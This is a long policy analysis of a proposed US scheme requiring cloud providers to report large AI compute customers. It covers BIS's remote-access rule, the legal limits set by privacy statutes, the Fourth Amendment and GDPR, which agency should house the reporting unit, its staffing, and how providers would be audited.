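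WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for contesting regulations in court, so a company that wants to challenge the rule might have to argue that BIS acted entirely outside its powers, or wait until BIS penalizes it.

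Separately, BIS claims that rentals of more than half a data center's compute have been illegal since 2023. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as explaining that the older control "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments addressed to a restricted company.

BIS could have needed a new rule even if the old one already covered rentals, because the two use different tests. Suppose a data center with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a company in Beijing. That is 60 percent of its chips but only about 9.5 million TPP, so the old rule would apply on BIS's reading and the new one would not. If a data center with 40,000 H100s rented out 4,000, the new rule would apply and the old one would not, because that is 63 million TPP but only 10 percent of its chips.

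How people understood the rules at the time is better evidence against BIS's reading. In April 2024, Allison and Triolo wrote that the October 2023 rules had not restricted cloud rentals. In January 2026, Wise wrote in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports and that companies had relied on this for nearly twenty years. National Law Review adds that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned delivering compute as a service, and mocks BIS for claiming that the ban had been there all along. Even BIS's own *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls", which implies that the existing controls did not go as far.

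BIS's reading is most plausible where someone built a data center for a single Chinese customer, because the chips were for that customer no matter who was named on the shipping papers. The reading is much less plausible for an ordinary cloud company whose largest customer happened to reach 51 percent, and such a company could argue that it had no fair warning.

The dispute could matter for years because the government has five years to bring a case. It could prosecute a November 2023 violation until November 2028. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes an August 2026 bill that would extend the period to ten years.

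### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported on November 17 that the bill had not passed the Senate, and it does not appear to have passed since. The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with Democratic majorities in both houses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the bill has not become law by then, it lapses and a member of Congress has to reintroduce it. Two Republicans and two Democrats back the Senate version, so the change of control may not hurt its chances much.

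The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can license and penalize. The bill's definition covers a foreign person who uses a network to access, from another location, an item under US jurisdiction, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The chips don't have to be abroad, so BIS could require a license for the Singapore company's rental in Virginia, which the November rule apparently doesn't cover.

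The bill would not apply to American customers or companies that use their own chips domestically. A Delaware company with a Chinese parent would probably count as American, but an engineer who logged in to its account from Shanghai would still be a foreign person. The ADVERSARIES Act, introduced in the Senate in August 2026, would require BIS to review whether US affiliates of listed companies can get products that their parents cannot, but the review itself would not restrict anyone.

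The bill also has no customer identification or reporting duty. BIS might add one by regulation to enforce its licenses. It would first have to inform two congressional committees of the risk it was addressing and the likely effect on the economy, but it would not need their approval.

### The Stored Communications Act

Power to regulate a cloud company does not automatically include power to collect its customers' records. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from knowingly giving the government records about a customer, whether a business or an individual. The Center for Democracy and Technology based its objection to the 2024 training reports on this federal privacy law.

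The act has several exceptions. The customer can consent, and the provider can disclose records in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The government can also compel disclosure, but it needs more authority for more revealing records:

| Record | What the government normally needs |
| --- | --- |
| Name, address, session times, internet addresses, type of service, means and source of payment | A subpoena |
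| Other customer records, probably including ownership papers and detailed chip activity | A court order based on specific facts relevant to a criminal investigation |
| The customer's code and data | In practice, a warrant |

Chip-hours are hard to classify because they could count either as session times and type of service or as part of the broader group of records that requires a court order.

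None of these exceptions fits a standing duty to report customers whom nobody is investigating. A regulation under IEEPA might not solve the problem, because an agency cannot repeal a statute, and a court could decide that the 1986 privacy law prevails over IEEPA, a more general emergency law from 1977. The 2024 proposal would have had a stronger legal basis for requiring companies to keep identity records, which officials could then request through the usual legal process.

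A new statute could authorize and require providers to file these reports despite the Stored Communications Act. Congress has done something similar for child sexual abuse material, which online companies must report to a national clearinghouse. The Stored Communications Act has an exception for those reports.

Without a new statute, customer consent is the best option. The provider could write into its contract that it will give the government specified records if the customer matches the published profile. Consent is easier to defend in a $43 million contract that lawyers negotiated than in terms that a small customer clicked through. Even so, if the government required every provider to demand consent, a customer could argue that it had no real choice. The 2024 proposal's definition of an identification program includes notifying customers about disclosures.

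Customers can also report on themselves, because the act restricts only the provider. A company that trains on its own chips and has no outside customer to protect can do the same.

The November rule mostly avoids the problem because the act allows a provider to give customer records, though not the customer's data, to a private company. A data center can therefore tell its chip supplier who its customers are, and the supplier can answer BIS's questions because it is not the customer's cloud company. A domestic scheme that sent reports through a private intermediary would look more like a deliberate attempt to get around the act, and a court might treat the intermediary as an agent of the government.

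### The Fourth Amendment

Congress can create exceptions to its own privacy law but not to the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The closest precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's main record-keeping and reporting duties. The Court found that requiring a bank to keep records was not a seizure, since the government still needed legal process to get them. It also upheld the duty to report cash transactions above $10,000, because the required information was limited and related to a legitimate purpose.

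Justice Powell, whose vote helped make the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions. A compute scheme would be safest if it copied the features the Court approved: a stated threshold, a fixed list of information and a clear reason for each item. A general duty to report anything interesting about a customer would be much easier to challenge in court.

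Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court decided that customers generally have no Fourth Amendment interest in their bank's records about them. Investigators had used subpoenas to get the checks and deposit slips of a man suspected of running an illegal whiskey still. The Court reasoned that these were the bank's business records and that the customer had voluntarily given the bank the information. A cloud company's invoices look much like those records, but its customers' training data is different because the company only stores it and normally promises not to look at it.

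*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) involved a city law that required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to police on demand, with up to six months in jail for managers who refused. The Court struck down the duty to show police the registers because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first, but it did not question the duty to keep them. A compute rule could therefore require routine reports with fixed contents, but if officials wanted the rest of the Singapore company's file, the provider should be able to challenge the demand before facing a penalty.

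*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) makes it less certain how far *Miller* applies. Investigators had used a court order under the Stored Communications Act to obtain a suspect's cell phone location records, which contained 12,898 location points over 127 days. The Court held that they needed a warrant, even though the records belonged to the phone company, because such records give an intimate picture of a person's life. It said that its ruling left *Miller* in place and did not call ordinary business records into question.

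A company's monthly total of chip-hours is far from that kind of record. A log of when and where each engineer connected is closer, especially if it covers several months. The scheme could comply by having providers report company totals and requiring a warrant for detailed records about individuals.

If the law required cloud providers to search their customers' code for dangerous projects, a court could treat the search as the government's own. The law on reporting child abuse material avoids this by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to search. A compute law could likewise limit the reporting duty to information that providers collect to run their business or openly request from customers.

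### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, so it mostly does not cover a company's name, tax number or chip-hours. But a full file on a French AI developer would also include its directors' birth dates and passport numbers, and perhaps its engineers' login records. An American provider that sent these to Washington would need a legal basis both for using the data this way and for sending it abroad.

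A US statute would not automatically give a provider a legal basis under the GDPR for processing personal data or a ground for transferring it to the US. The GDPR lets companies process data to meet a legal obligation, but only one that comes from EU or national law. It also restricts compliance with foreign authorities' orders to transfer data unless there is an international agreement or another permitted ground. A provider might argue that it has a legitimate interest in obeying US law, but it would have to weigh that against the interests of the people named. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

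Under the EU's Data Act, cloud companies must also take steps to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if the disclosure would conflict with EU or national law. This rule clearly protects a customer's model weights, but it is unclear how far it applies to the provider's own billing records.

Allison and Triolo expected Europeans to compare a US customer-reporting rule with the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law on US access to data held abroad. That law caused a backlash in France. French AI experts had already warned President Macron that Biden's plan raised privacy and trade-secret concerns and could "reinforce American dominance". The rule could also help activists who want European courts to end the current arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. Those courts struck down two earlier ones, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of US surveillance.

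The simplest way to comply is to report less personal information. For a European customer, the first report could name the company, its corporate owners and its total compute, while the provider would keep directors' details in Europe. American officials who needed those details could ask the customer's government for help.

Allison and Triolo go further, suggesting that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. American cloud companies would only confirm that the customer had notified its government. European law could then provide the legal basis. This would work well for a census of frontier developers but poorly for catching the Singapore company, whose own government might also know nothing about its owners.

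### Is billing data enough?

The strongest privacy objection concerns what a reporting system can become. A provider can report a customer because of a business relationship or a director's job, without evidence of wrongdoing, and the customer may never see the report. A list of large compute customers also shows who is about to train a new model, so a leak would help competitors and foreign spies. Once the system exists, the government can extend it by lowering the reporting threshold. A system that covers a hundred companies today could later cover university laboratories, or a newspaper analyzing leaked government files.

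Banking gives this worry some support. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from the early 1970s, when it was worth about $80,000 in today's money. Inflation has since widened surveillance without anyone having to vote for it. Fixed compute thresholds could have the same effect, because the same number of FLOP gets cheaper every year.

Supporters can reply that the government needs only the kind of information on an invoice, which providers already have. Knowing that a company rented 4,000 H100s for 90 days reveals nothing about its training data or its users' conversations. This reply is largely right for a census, because a customer's name and chip-hours are enough for officials to know whom to contact.

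It fails for a high-risk profile because billing records are enough to determine only one of Egan and Heim's twelve risk factors, an unusually large order, though they offer clues about a few others.

| What officials want to know | What billing records show | What else the provider would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the customer | The account holder and billing address | Ownership papers |
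| Where the money came from | Who paid | Investment agreements and bank statements |
| Whether a director works for a foreign military laboratory | Nothing | A signed declaration, perhaps checked against public sources |
| Whether data is going to a country of concern | Perhaps a total volume of traffic | Network records by destination |
| Whether use fits the stated purpose | Chips and hours | A project description and patterns of chip activity |

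Some kinds of extra evidence are much more intrusive than others. Asking for ownership papers is routine in a large contract, and the customer knows what it is handing over. Affiliation is more sensitive because it concerns a named person who may not have consented. The provider could ask only about current jobs, as under the sample profile, and leave the answer out of the report unless it contributed to the match.

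Network records are the hardest case because even to report total traffic by country, which seems fairly harmless, the provider has to record where each connection goes. Those records could also identify an engineer who calls home from the office. The provider could add up the traffic each day, keep the country totals and delete the underlying records after a short period, unless it needs them for security. Detailed chip activity raises a similar problem, since researchers have used it to work out what type of model was running.

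A scheme could limit reporting to the information its purpose requires. Providers would report the name and compute of every customer above the frontier threshold, and would ask for ownership and funding documents before the rental began. They would report traffic totals or evidence about a director only when these helped to establish a match, and officials would need a court's approval to get anything more detailed. The statute could also require Congress to vote before the threshold fell below its original level. That would make the scheme slower to respond if dangerous models became much cheaper to train, but it would stop an agency from deciding on its own to extend the reports to thousands of ordinary customers.

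## Setting up the government unit

Whatever law supports the scheme, someone in government has to read the reports and decide what to do about them. Egan and Heim would give this work to a new Department of Commerce unit that would also be responsible for AI regulatory policy generally. The unit would borrow expertise from BIS, FinCEN and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and work closely with the Defense and State departments. Egan and Heim don't estimate how many people it would need. Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that Commerce is the right department.

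### What the unit would do

| Job | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Write the rules and the high-risk profile with industry | Lawyers, engineers who understand AI clusters, and intelligence on current front companies |
| Answer providers' questions | Staff who can quickly give an answer that the provider may rely on |
| Receive and store reports | One filing system, a standard form and strong security |
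| Analyze reports | Analysts who can trace ownership and have clearance to search classified records |
| Refer cases | Named contacts in other agencies, and deadlines for their replies |
| Check providers | Inspectors with a legal right to see the files |
| Revise the threshold and profile | A record of how each earlier case ended |

The unit should answer providers' questions quickly, because a provider with a $43 million order on hold can't wait two months to learn whether a director's part-time post in Macau matters. It should publish its answers with the names removed, so that a small GPU cloud gets the same advice as Amazon.

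The unit's analysts would depend heavily on other agencies' records. Without access to old export investigations, for example, an analyst would know little more about the Singapore company than its provider did.

US agencies have trouble sharing such records even when the law gives them a joint task. The Defense, Energy and State departments help BIS review export license applications. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, found that they lack ready access to all the relevant information, which BIS keeps in several classified and unclassified systems. Officials from these departments also complained that BIS sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

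Referral means handing a case to an agency with stronger powers. The unit might be able to question a provider and order a short hold, but BIS can put a company on the Entity List and the FBI can arrest people. A referral can take a long time to produce results. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, in 2024. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that officials inspected the company's site in June 2025 and the Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal case. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). A customer could have completed five consecutive three-month rentals in the 17 months between the inspection and the listing.

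Criminal investigators sometimes want a suspect to keep trading while they collect evidence, so some of that delay may have been deliberate. A compute scheme could allow for this and still set a deadline. An agency receiving a referral would have 30 days to act or explain in writing why it was waiting, and the unit would tell Congress each year how many cases were overdue.

### Five possible homes

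| Home | Legal powers | Technical skill | Access to intelligence | Independence | Conflict with trade promotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New AI unit in Commerce | None at first | Would have to hire | Through other agencies | Low | High |
| BIS | Strong over exports, weak at home | Good on chips | Good | Low | High |
| Commerce's technology supply-chain office | Emergency powers over foreign threats | Good on networks and software | Good | Low | Moderate |
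| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None over cloud companies | Best on AI models | Limited | Low | Moderate |
| Separate bureau modeled on FinCEN | Whatever Congress grants | Would have to hire | Good, if in the Treasury | Higher, with its own budget | Lower |

These ratings are judgments. The four offices within Commerce get the same rating for independence because they all answer to the same secretary. Commerce also has a large agency that helps American companies sell abroad. A unit that reports a cloud company's best customers will sometimes lose that company a sale, and the company is likely to complain to the secretary.

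The best argument for Egan and Heim's choice of a new unit is that it would have a single purpose, but it would start without staff, systems or security clearances. BIS already has most of these, knows who buys advanced chips, and now administers the remote-access rule. But its powers mostly concern items that leave the country, and it has other work, including the investigations behind many of President Trump's tariffs.

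The supply-chain office, formally the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, is part of BIS but doesn't run export controls. It deals with technology from hostile countries that could be used for spying or sabotage in the United States, and it currently works mainly on a rule that keeps Chinese and Russian software out of American cars. Commerce's 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have gone into the part of the federal regulations that this office administers, so the office is the easiest place to start a scheme for foreign customers without waiting for Congress.

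The office may also have some room for new work. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the car rule should become more routine and that BIS would then consider new rules for other sectors (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He did not ask for more money for the office. Judging by GAO's account of the office's origins, a new unit might take a few years to become useful. BIS added the office in fiscal year 2022, Congress funded 104 positions for it in 2023, and the final car rule came out in January 2025.

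The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, probably knows more about frontier models than any other civilian office in the government. Its testing has relied on voluntary agreements with developers, and a developer might be less willing to share an unreleased model with an office that also collected reports about the developer. The center would be more useful lending engineers to the unit to help judge whether an order fits the project a customer describes.

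A separate bureau would need a statute, but so would any scheme that covers American customers. If Congress put the bureau in the Treasury, its staff would work alongside the officials who run the sanctions list and an office that belongs to the US intelligence community. Commerce has no equivalent of that office. However, the bureau would have to build its knowledge of AI computing from almost nothing.

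### The dispute over the November rule

The remote-access rule is unusually good evidence on whether agencies agree about restricting compute, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publicly disowned it. Although the rule went out in Kessler's name, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's press release, describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies often help draft one another's rules, but they rarely announce it. WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips* reports that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, considers BIS's distancing itself from the rule unprecedented.

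The same departments had already disagreed over Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, Defense and State had all favored restricting the company, but only Commerce had the power to do it, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*. "Commerce has the pen", he said, as reported by Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*. An interagency committee can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the listings, so in practice it can apparently delay a listing. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid worsening relations with China, which is a foreign-policy reason.

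The White House eventually got both the rule and the listing, but it took months of argument among cabinet secretaries and a scandal at Nvidia. Nobody will put that much effort into an ordinary report, such as one on an eight-month-old company from Singapore, so the department in charge of the case will decide what happens.

If the unit were in the Treasury, the department might not always act on its reports. Treasury Secretary Bessent has also led trade talks with China, so the department sometimes has reason to go easy on a Chinese company, and a later secretary might care less about chips. Letting more than one agency see the reports would be a better precaution than relying on the Treasury alone. If officials from Defense and Justice could read every report and require a written decision within a fixed time, a reluctant secretary would find it harder to ignore a report.

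### How FinCEN is built

FinCEN writes the anti-money-laundering rules, receives and analyzes the reports, and penalizes companies that break the rules. It leaves most routine examinations to other agencies. For example, federal bank regulators examine banks, and the Internal Revenue Service examines businesses such as check cashers and money transmitters. In a recent operation along the Mexican border, FinCEN used data analysis to pick out more than 100 of these businesses. FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* states that the operation led to six notices of investigation, over 50 warning letters and dozens of referrals to the Internal Revenue Service for examination.

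Delegating inspections lets a small bureau supervise a very large industry. A compute unit couldn't easily do the same, because no agency already inspects cloud companies to check on their AI customers. The unit would have to do its own inspections or pay outside auditors, though it would have far fewer companies to cover.

Egan and Heim wrote that the 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN $229 million, an increase of $39 million, and 350 staff. According to FinCEN, Congress appropriated $190.2 million in both 2023 and 2024, and the agency had 271 staff in 2024. Egan and Heim seem to have used the amount the president requested, because $229 million is almost exactly $39 million more than $190.2 million. FinCEN's appropriation has fallen slightly since 2024.

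| | FinCEN | BIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding, fiscal year 2026 | $185.2 million | $235 million |
| Staff | 273 | 585 funded positions in 2024, about 9 percent of them vacant |
| Request for fiscal year 2027 | $210.2 million and 314 staff | $450 million and 1,077 positions |

FinCEN received nearly 29 million filings in fiscal year 2025, or about 106,000 for each employee, so its staff can read only a tiny share of them. Instead, investigators search the reports when they already have a name. In 2024, 89 percent of the law enforcement and regulatory users whom FinCEN surveyed said that the data they looked up had helped to detect or deter crime. The banks' complaint that investigators follow up on few of their reports can also be true, because FinCEN surveyed people who had searched the data, and most reports may never turn up in a search.

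A compute unit should copy FinCEN's legal structure, which puts rule-writing, analysis and enforcement in one agency. It would have little use for FinCEN's way of working, because it would receive hundreds of reports and could read all of them.

### BIS's money and staff

BIS's work has grown faster than its staff. GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. More than half of the increase went to the new supply-chain office, while the division that handles licensing grew only from 217 positions to 218. Over the same period, BIS took on new controls on Russia and China and responsibility for exports of many firearms. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after 2017. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation to make a new one.

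Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS's enforcement staff were "spread too thin", with more cases and leads than they could handle. He wanted to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669. According to *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, the new positions would include 290 agents, more than doubling the current number. RedState, citing The Atlantic, puts the current number of agents at fewer than 200, about a dozen of them overseas.

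Congress may not agree to all of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $303 million for fiscal year 2026 (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). Congress provided $235 million, a little over three-quarters of the request, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). The bureau also may not receive all the money Congress appropriates. In March 2025, the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had designated for BIS as emergency funding. Senators said this was 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget and called the withholding illegal, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

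Lost staff are harder to replace than lost funding. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees left Commerce over 18 months, including experts in semiconductors and export enforcement. The Atlantic also reported that Commerce had moved BIS agents onto Lutnick's personal security detail, three or four at a time. Commerce acknowledged temporary assignments and said the secretary faced an unusually high level of credible threats. Losing four of its nearly 200 agents has a modest effect on BIS, but a unit of 25 people would lose about a sixth of its staff. A small unit inside a large department therefore needs a rule that the department can't move the unit's people or money elsewhere without notifying Congress.

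If Congress added the compute scheme to BIS's duties without adding staff, the reports would probably go uninvestigated, like the cases and leads its agents already can't get to.

### How many people the unit would need

The earlier example of 20,000 large customers produced 418 matches a year, most of them mistaken. Suppose the providers report all of these, and each report takes an analyst 20 hours:

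418 × 20 = 8,360 hours

A federal employee has about 1,700 working hours a year after holidays, leave and training, so this is enough work for five full-time analysts. This estimate is quite sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Reports a year | Hours each | Analysts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 418 | 20 | 5 |
| Providers clear half of the mistaken matches | 218 | 20 | 3 |
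| The profile wrongly flags 5 percent of customers instead of 2 | 1,017 | 20 | 12 |
| Customers match if they meet either of two criteria | 2,378 | 20 | 28 |
| Each report takes three times as long | 418 | 60 | 15 |
| The scheme covers 100 frontier customers and providers report them all | 100 | 40 | 2 |

When the profile wrongly flags 5 percent of customers, the government pays for seven more analysts and finds no additional customers of concern. Improving the profile, or helping providers clear mistaken matches themselves, would often be a better use of money than paying for analysts.

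The 20 hours is also an average of very unequal cases. If analysts could dismiss each of the 400 mistaken matches in four hours, or 1,600 hours in all, they could spend 375 hours on each of the 18 real cases and the total would be almost the same. About four-fifths of the work would then concern those 18 customers, though the analysts wouldn't know at the start which ones they were.

Reports also won't arrive evenly. If BIS added a large Chinese group to the Entity List and providers sent in 40 reports the following week, the unit would have 800 hours of work. Five analysts work about 165 hours a week in total, so they would need nearly five weeks. But under the procedure suggested earlier, a provider could release the chips if the unit hadn't replied within ten days. The unit would therefore need to sort reports on the day they arrived, starting with new orders for large clusters, and be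 able to call on a few trained people elsewhere in government.

Analysts would be only a small part of the unit. A plausible first team might have

- five analysts
- four engineers
- four lawyers and rule-writers
- four inspectors
- three people for systems and security
- two to answer providers' questions
- two for work with other agencies and countries
- a director.

At FinCEN's average of about $225,000 per employee in pay and benefits, a team of 25 would have a payroll of $5.6 million. Engineers may cost more, since BIS's request for 38 engineers and technical experts works out to about $308,000 per position. FinCEN's total spending is roughly four times its payroll, mostly because of contractors and computer systems. The same ratio would put the unit's total at about $22 million, which is probably too high for an office that handles hundreds of reports instead of millions. Even at $22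 million, the unit would cost much less than the $179 million increase that BIS wants for enforcement alone.

If the government lowered the threshold to the level of the remote-access rule, the unit might have to be many times larger.

### Bills that would create an oversight office

The bill closest to Egan and Heim's idea was the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced in December 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The office would have worked with frontier developers, data centers and IaaS providers to keep AI from helping anyone make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. This job is wider than receiving customer reports because it includes the safety of the models.

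Romney and several of the same senators had published a framework that April. It proposed that companies renting out large amounts of AI computing should report heavy use and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. It listed Commerce, the Department of Energy, an interagency body and a new agency as possible overseers. The bill put Commerce in charge. It lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended and Romney retired from the Senate.

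A Senate-confirmed under secretary would have had more standing than the head of a unit several levels down in BIS, and could have testified to Congress directly. But the under secretary would still have reported to the secretary of Commerce, as Kessler does, so the bill would not have prevented a dispute like the one over Megaspeed.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a testing program run by the Department of Energy. It would not require cloud companies to report their customers. The department would still be a serious candidate to house the unit that enforces such reporting. It has very large computers, its own intelligence office and laboratories that handle nuclear secrets, and it has little stake in selling chips abroad.

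Several bills from 2026 deal with related problems. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte that would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved 42 to 2 in January, would give Congress 30 days to block certain licenses for chip exports to China. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a bill that would reform BIS's licensing and create technical advisory committees. These bills address models, chip exports and licensing procedure, so Congress would still have to decide who should collect reports on compute customers.

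Democrats who expect to run the Senate from January are also debating whether to set up a new committee on AI. Its design could affect the unit considerably. An office that answers to one interested committee avoids the contradictory instructions that come from answering to five, and it can complain to that committee when its department takes away its staff.

### Keeping industry from steering the unit

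The unit would need the cloud companies' help, because they understand their own systems far better than officials do. Regulatory capture usually begins with this kind of dependence. A company says a criterion is impractical, officials cannot tell whether this is true, and they drop the criterion. To guard against this, Egan and Heim want outside experts involved, including AI researchers and officials from places with experience of regulating AI, such as the European Union.

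Expertise would not prevent direct pressure on the unit. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, four people familiar with BIS's enforcement division said dozens of investigations involving Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025. One source counted 50 or 60 cases and said officials cut them back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Another said Nvidia's chief counsel and Kessler spoke several times a day. Investigators reportedly became so frustrated that they began taking cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Lutnick called any claim of interference "completely false".

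All four sources were anonymous, and former employees can have grudges, but some of what they and their colleagues allege matches the public record. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials said that additions to the Entity List had stopped completely, and the Federal Register showed none after October 9, 2025. Kessler, by contrast, testified that enforcement was stronger than ever and reported a large rise in penalties. But the three settlements he named concerned chipmaking equipment, design software, and micro-electronics and car software, so they are weak evidence of how BIS treated Nvidia's customers. On November 20, Commerce's inspector general opened a review of BIS's oversight of advanced chips, which may resolve some of these questions.

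A pause in listings could also have come from the White House's trade policy toward China, without any company asking for it. The unit would need much the same safeguard in either case, which is a record of any interference. Staff would log every contact with a provider, chipmaker or customer about an open case, and nobody above the unit's director could close a case without signing a written reason. An inspector general could then compare the log with the cases that ended early.

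If most members of an advisory committee work for large cloud companies, the committee gives those companies another way to lobby, with the added authority of technical advice. At least half of the seats could go to people with no financial interest in a provider or chipmaker. Barring staff from joining a regulated company for a year after they leave the unit would also help, although it might deter some of the engineers the unit most needs.

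### One database of future AI projects

The unit's files would show who was about to train a large model and where the chips were. A foreign intelligence service could use this information to choose which data center to break into.

FinCEN has moved its main systems to a government cloud with a high security rating and requires users to log in with more than a password. Its IT security and compliance work costs about $3.8 million in 2026, according to FinCEN (2026). A smaller unit would need much of the same protection, since the cost of securing a system depends more on who tries to attack it than on how many files it holds. Security also makes systems less convenient to use. The share of users satisfied with FinCEN's search system fell from 81 to 74 percent in the year it moved to the new cloud, though the move may not be the only reason.

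The unit would need to protect its reports from its own employees as well as from outside hackers. In 2020, BuzzFeed News and other outlets published stories based on about 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports, a tiny fraction of FinCEN's collection. At 418 reports a year, a compute unit would take five years to collect that many, so one careless or angry employee could copy everything it had.

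The unit's best safeguard is to hold less data. If providers keep the detailed files, the unit's database needs to contain little besides the reports, with customers' names stored separately from their orders. The system would record every search and stop anyone from downloading more than a few reports a day. A year after officials dismissed a match, the unit could delete the customer's name and keep only the facts it needs to improve the profile.

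Removing names from old reports would make it harder to spot patterns over time. A holding company that looked harmless in 2027 might reappear behind three new customers in 2029, and an analyst would miss it if its name had been removed from the first report. The unit could preserve most of its ability to spot such patterns by keeping a scrambled version of each name, which it could compare with names in new reports but not read.

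### Other uses of the reports

Governments find new uses for data they already hold. FinCEN's 2027 budget request, for example, includes a new group to search banks' reports for signs of child smuggling and sexual abuse, and more work on fraud. Few people would object to either, but a cloud customer's file could also be used for purposes its provider never had in mind, such as a tax audit, an immigration case against a director, or a dispute between the president and an AI company.

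If the unit sits in the Commerce Department, the most likely misuse of its data would be in trade policy. For example, an official preparing to negotiate with France might want to know how much computing power French developers rent from American cloud providers and how quickly they could replace it. If foreign customers thought their orders were being used this way, they would have good reason to leave, as would their governments to refuse to adopt matching rules.

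The statute could limit use of the reports to enforcing the scheme, enforcing export controls and sanctions, and investigating serious threats to public safety, and require a court order for any other use. It could also forbid the unit to share reports with trade negotiators or officials who promote exports. Finally, it could require courts and agencies to exclude evidence obtained in breach of these limits. This exclusion matters most because it removes officials' reason to ask for information they aren't allowed to use.

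## Checking providers and penalizing failures

A cloud company that files no reports may have no risky customers, or it may not be looking for them. US bank regulators faced the same uncertainty in the early years of the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to report large cash transactions.

According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* (1981), examiners cited only about 1 percent of the institutions they examined between 1977 and 1980 for failing to file. But the official who ran a 1979 Customs Service study concluded that as many as half of the Federal Reserve's member banks had filed nothing in the first three months of 1978. Treasury doubted this, partly because many reports were too incomplete for a computer to identify the bank that sent them. Some small banks also probably had nothing to report. Yet Treasury had no estimate of its own,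 and the examiners' procedures didn't include reviewing the reports.

### Testing a provider that files nothing

The simplest test is to redo the provider's review on a sample of customer files. Suppose a provider has 200 large customers and failed to report 10 that it should have. An inspector who reads 20 files at random has a 66 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10, and reading 60 files raises the chance to 97 percent. If the provider missed only one customer, reading 20 files gives a 10 percent chance of finding it. Random sampling is therefore a good way to expose a careless provider, but it will often miss a rare mistake. The inspector should also read every file in which the provider cleared a match, since a provider that wanted to protect a sale would probably do so by clearing a match it should have reported.

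Sampling customer files can't find a customer who has no file, so the unit also needs figures from someone other than the provider. The Los Angeles Times article *IRS Believes $10,000-Cash Bank Transactions Will Lead to Mobsters* (1985) explains how Treasury compared the cash building up at regional Federal Reserve banks with the transactions that local banks had reported. A mismatch in Massachusetts in 1982 led to the investigation that caught the Bank of Boston.

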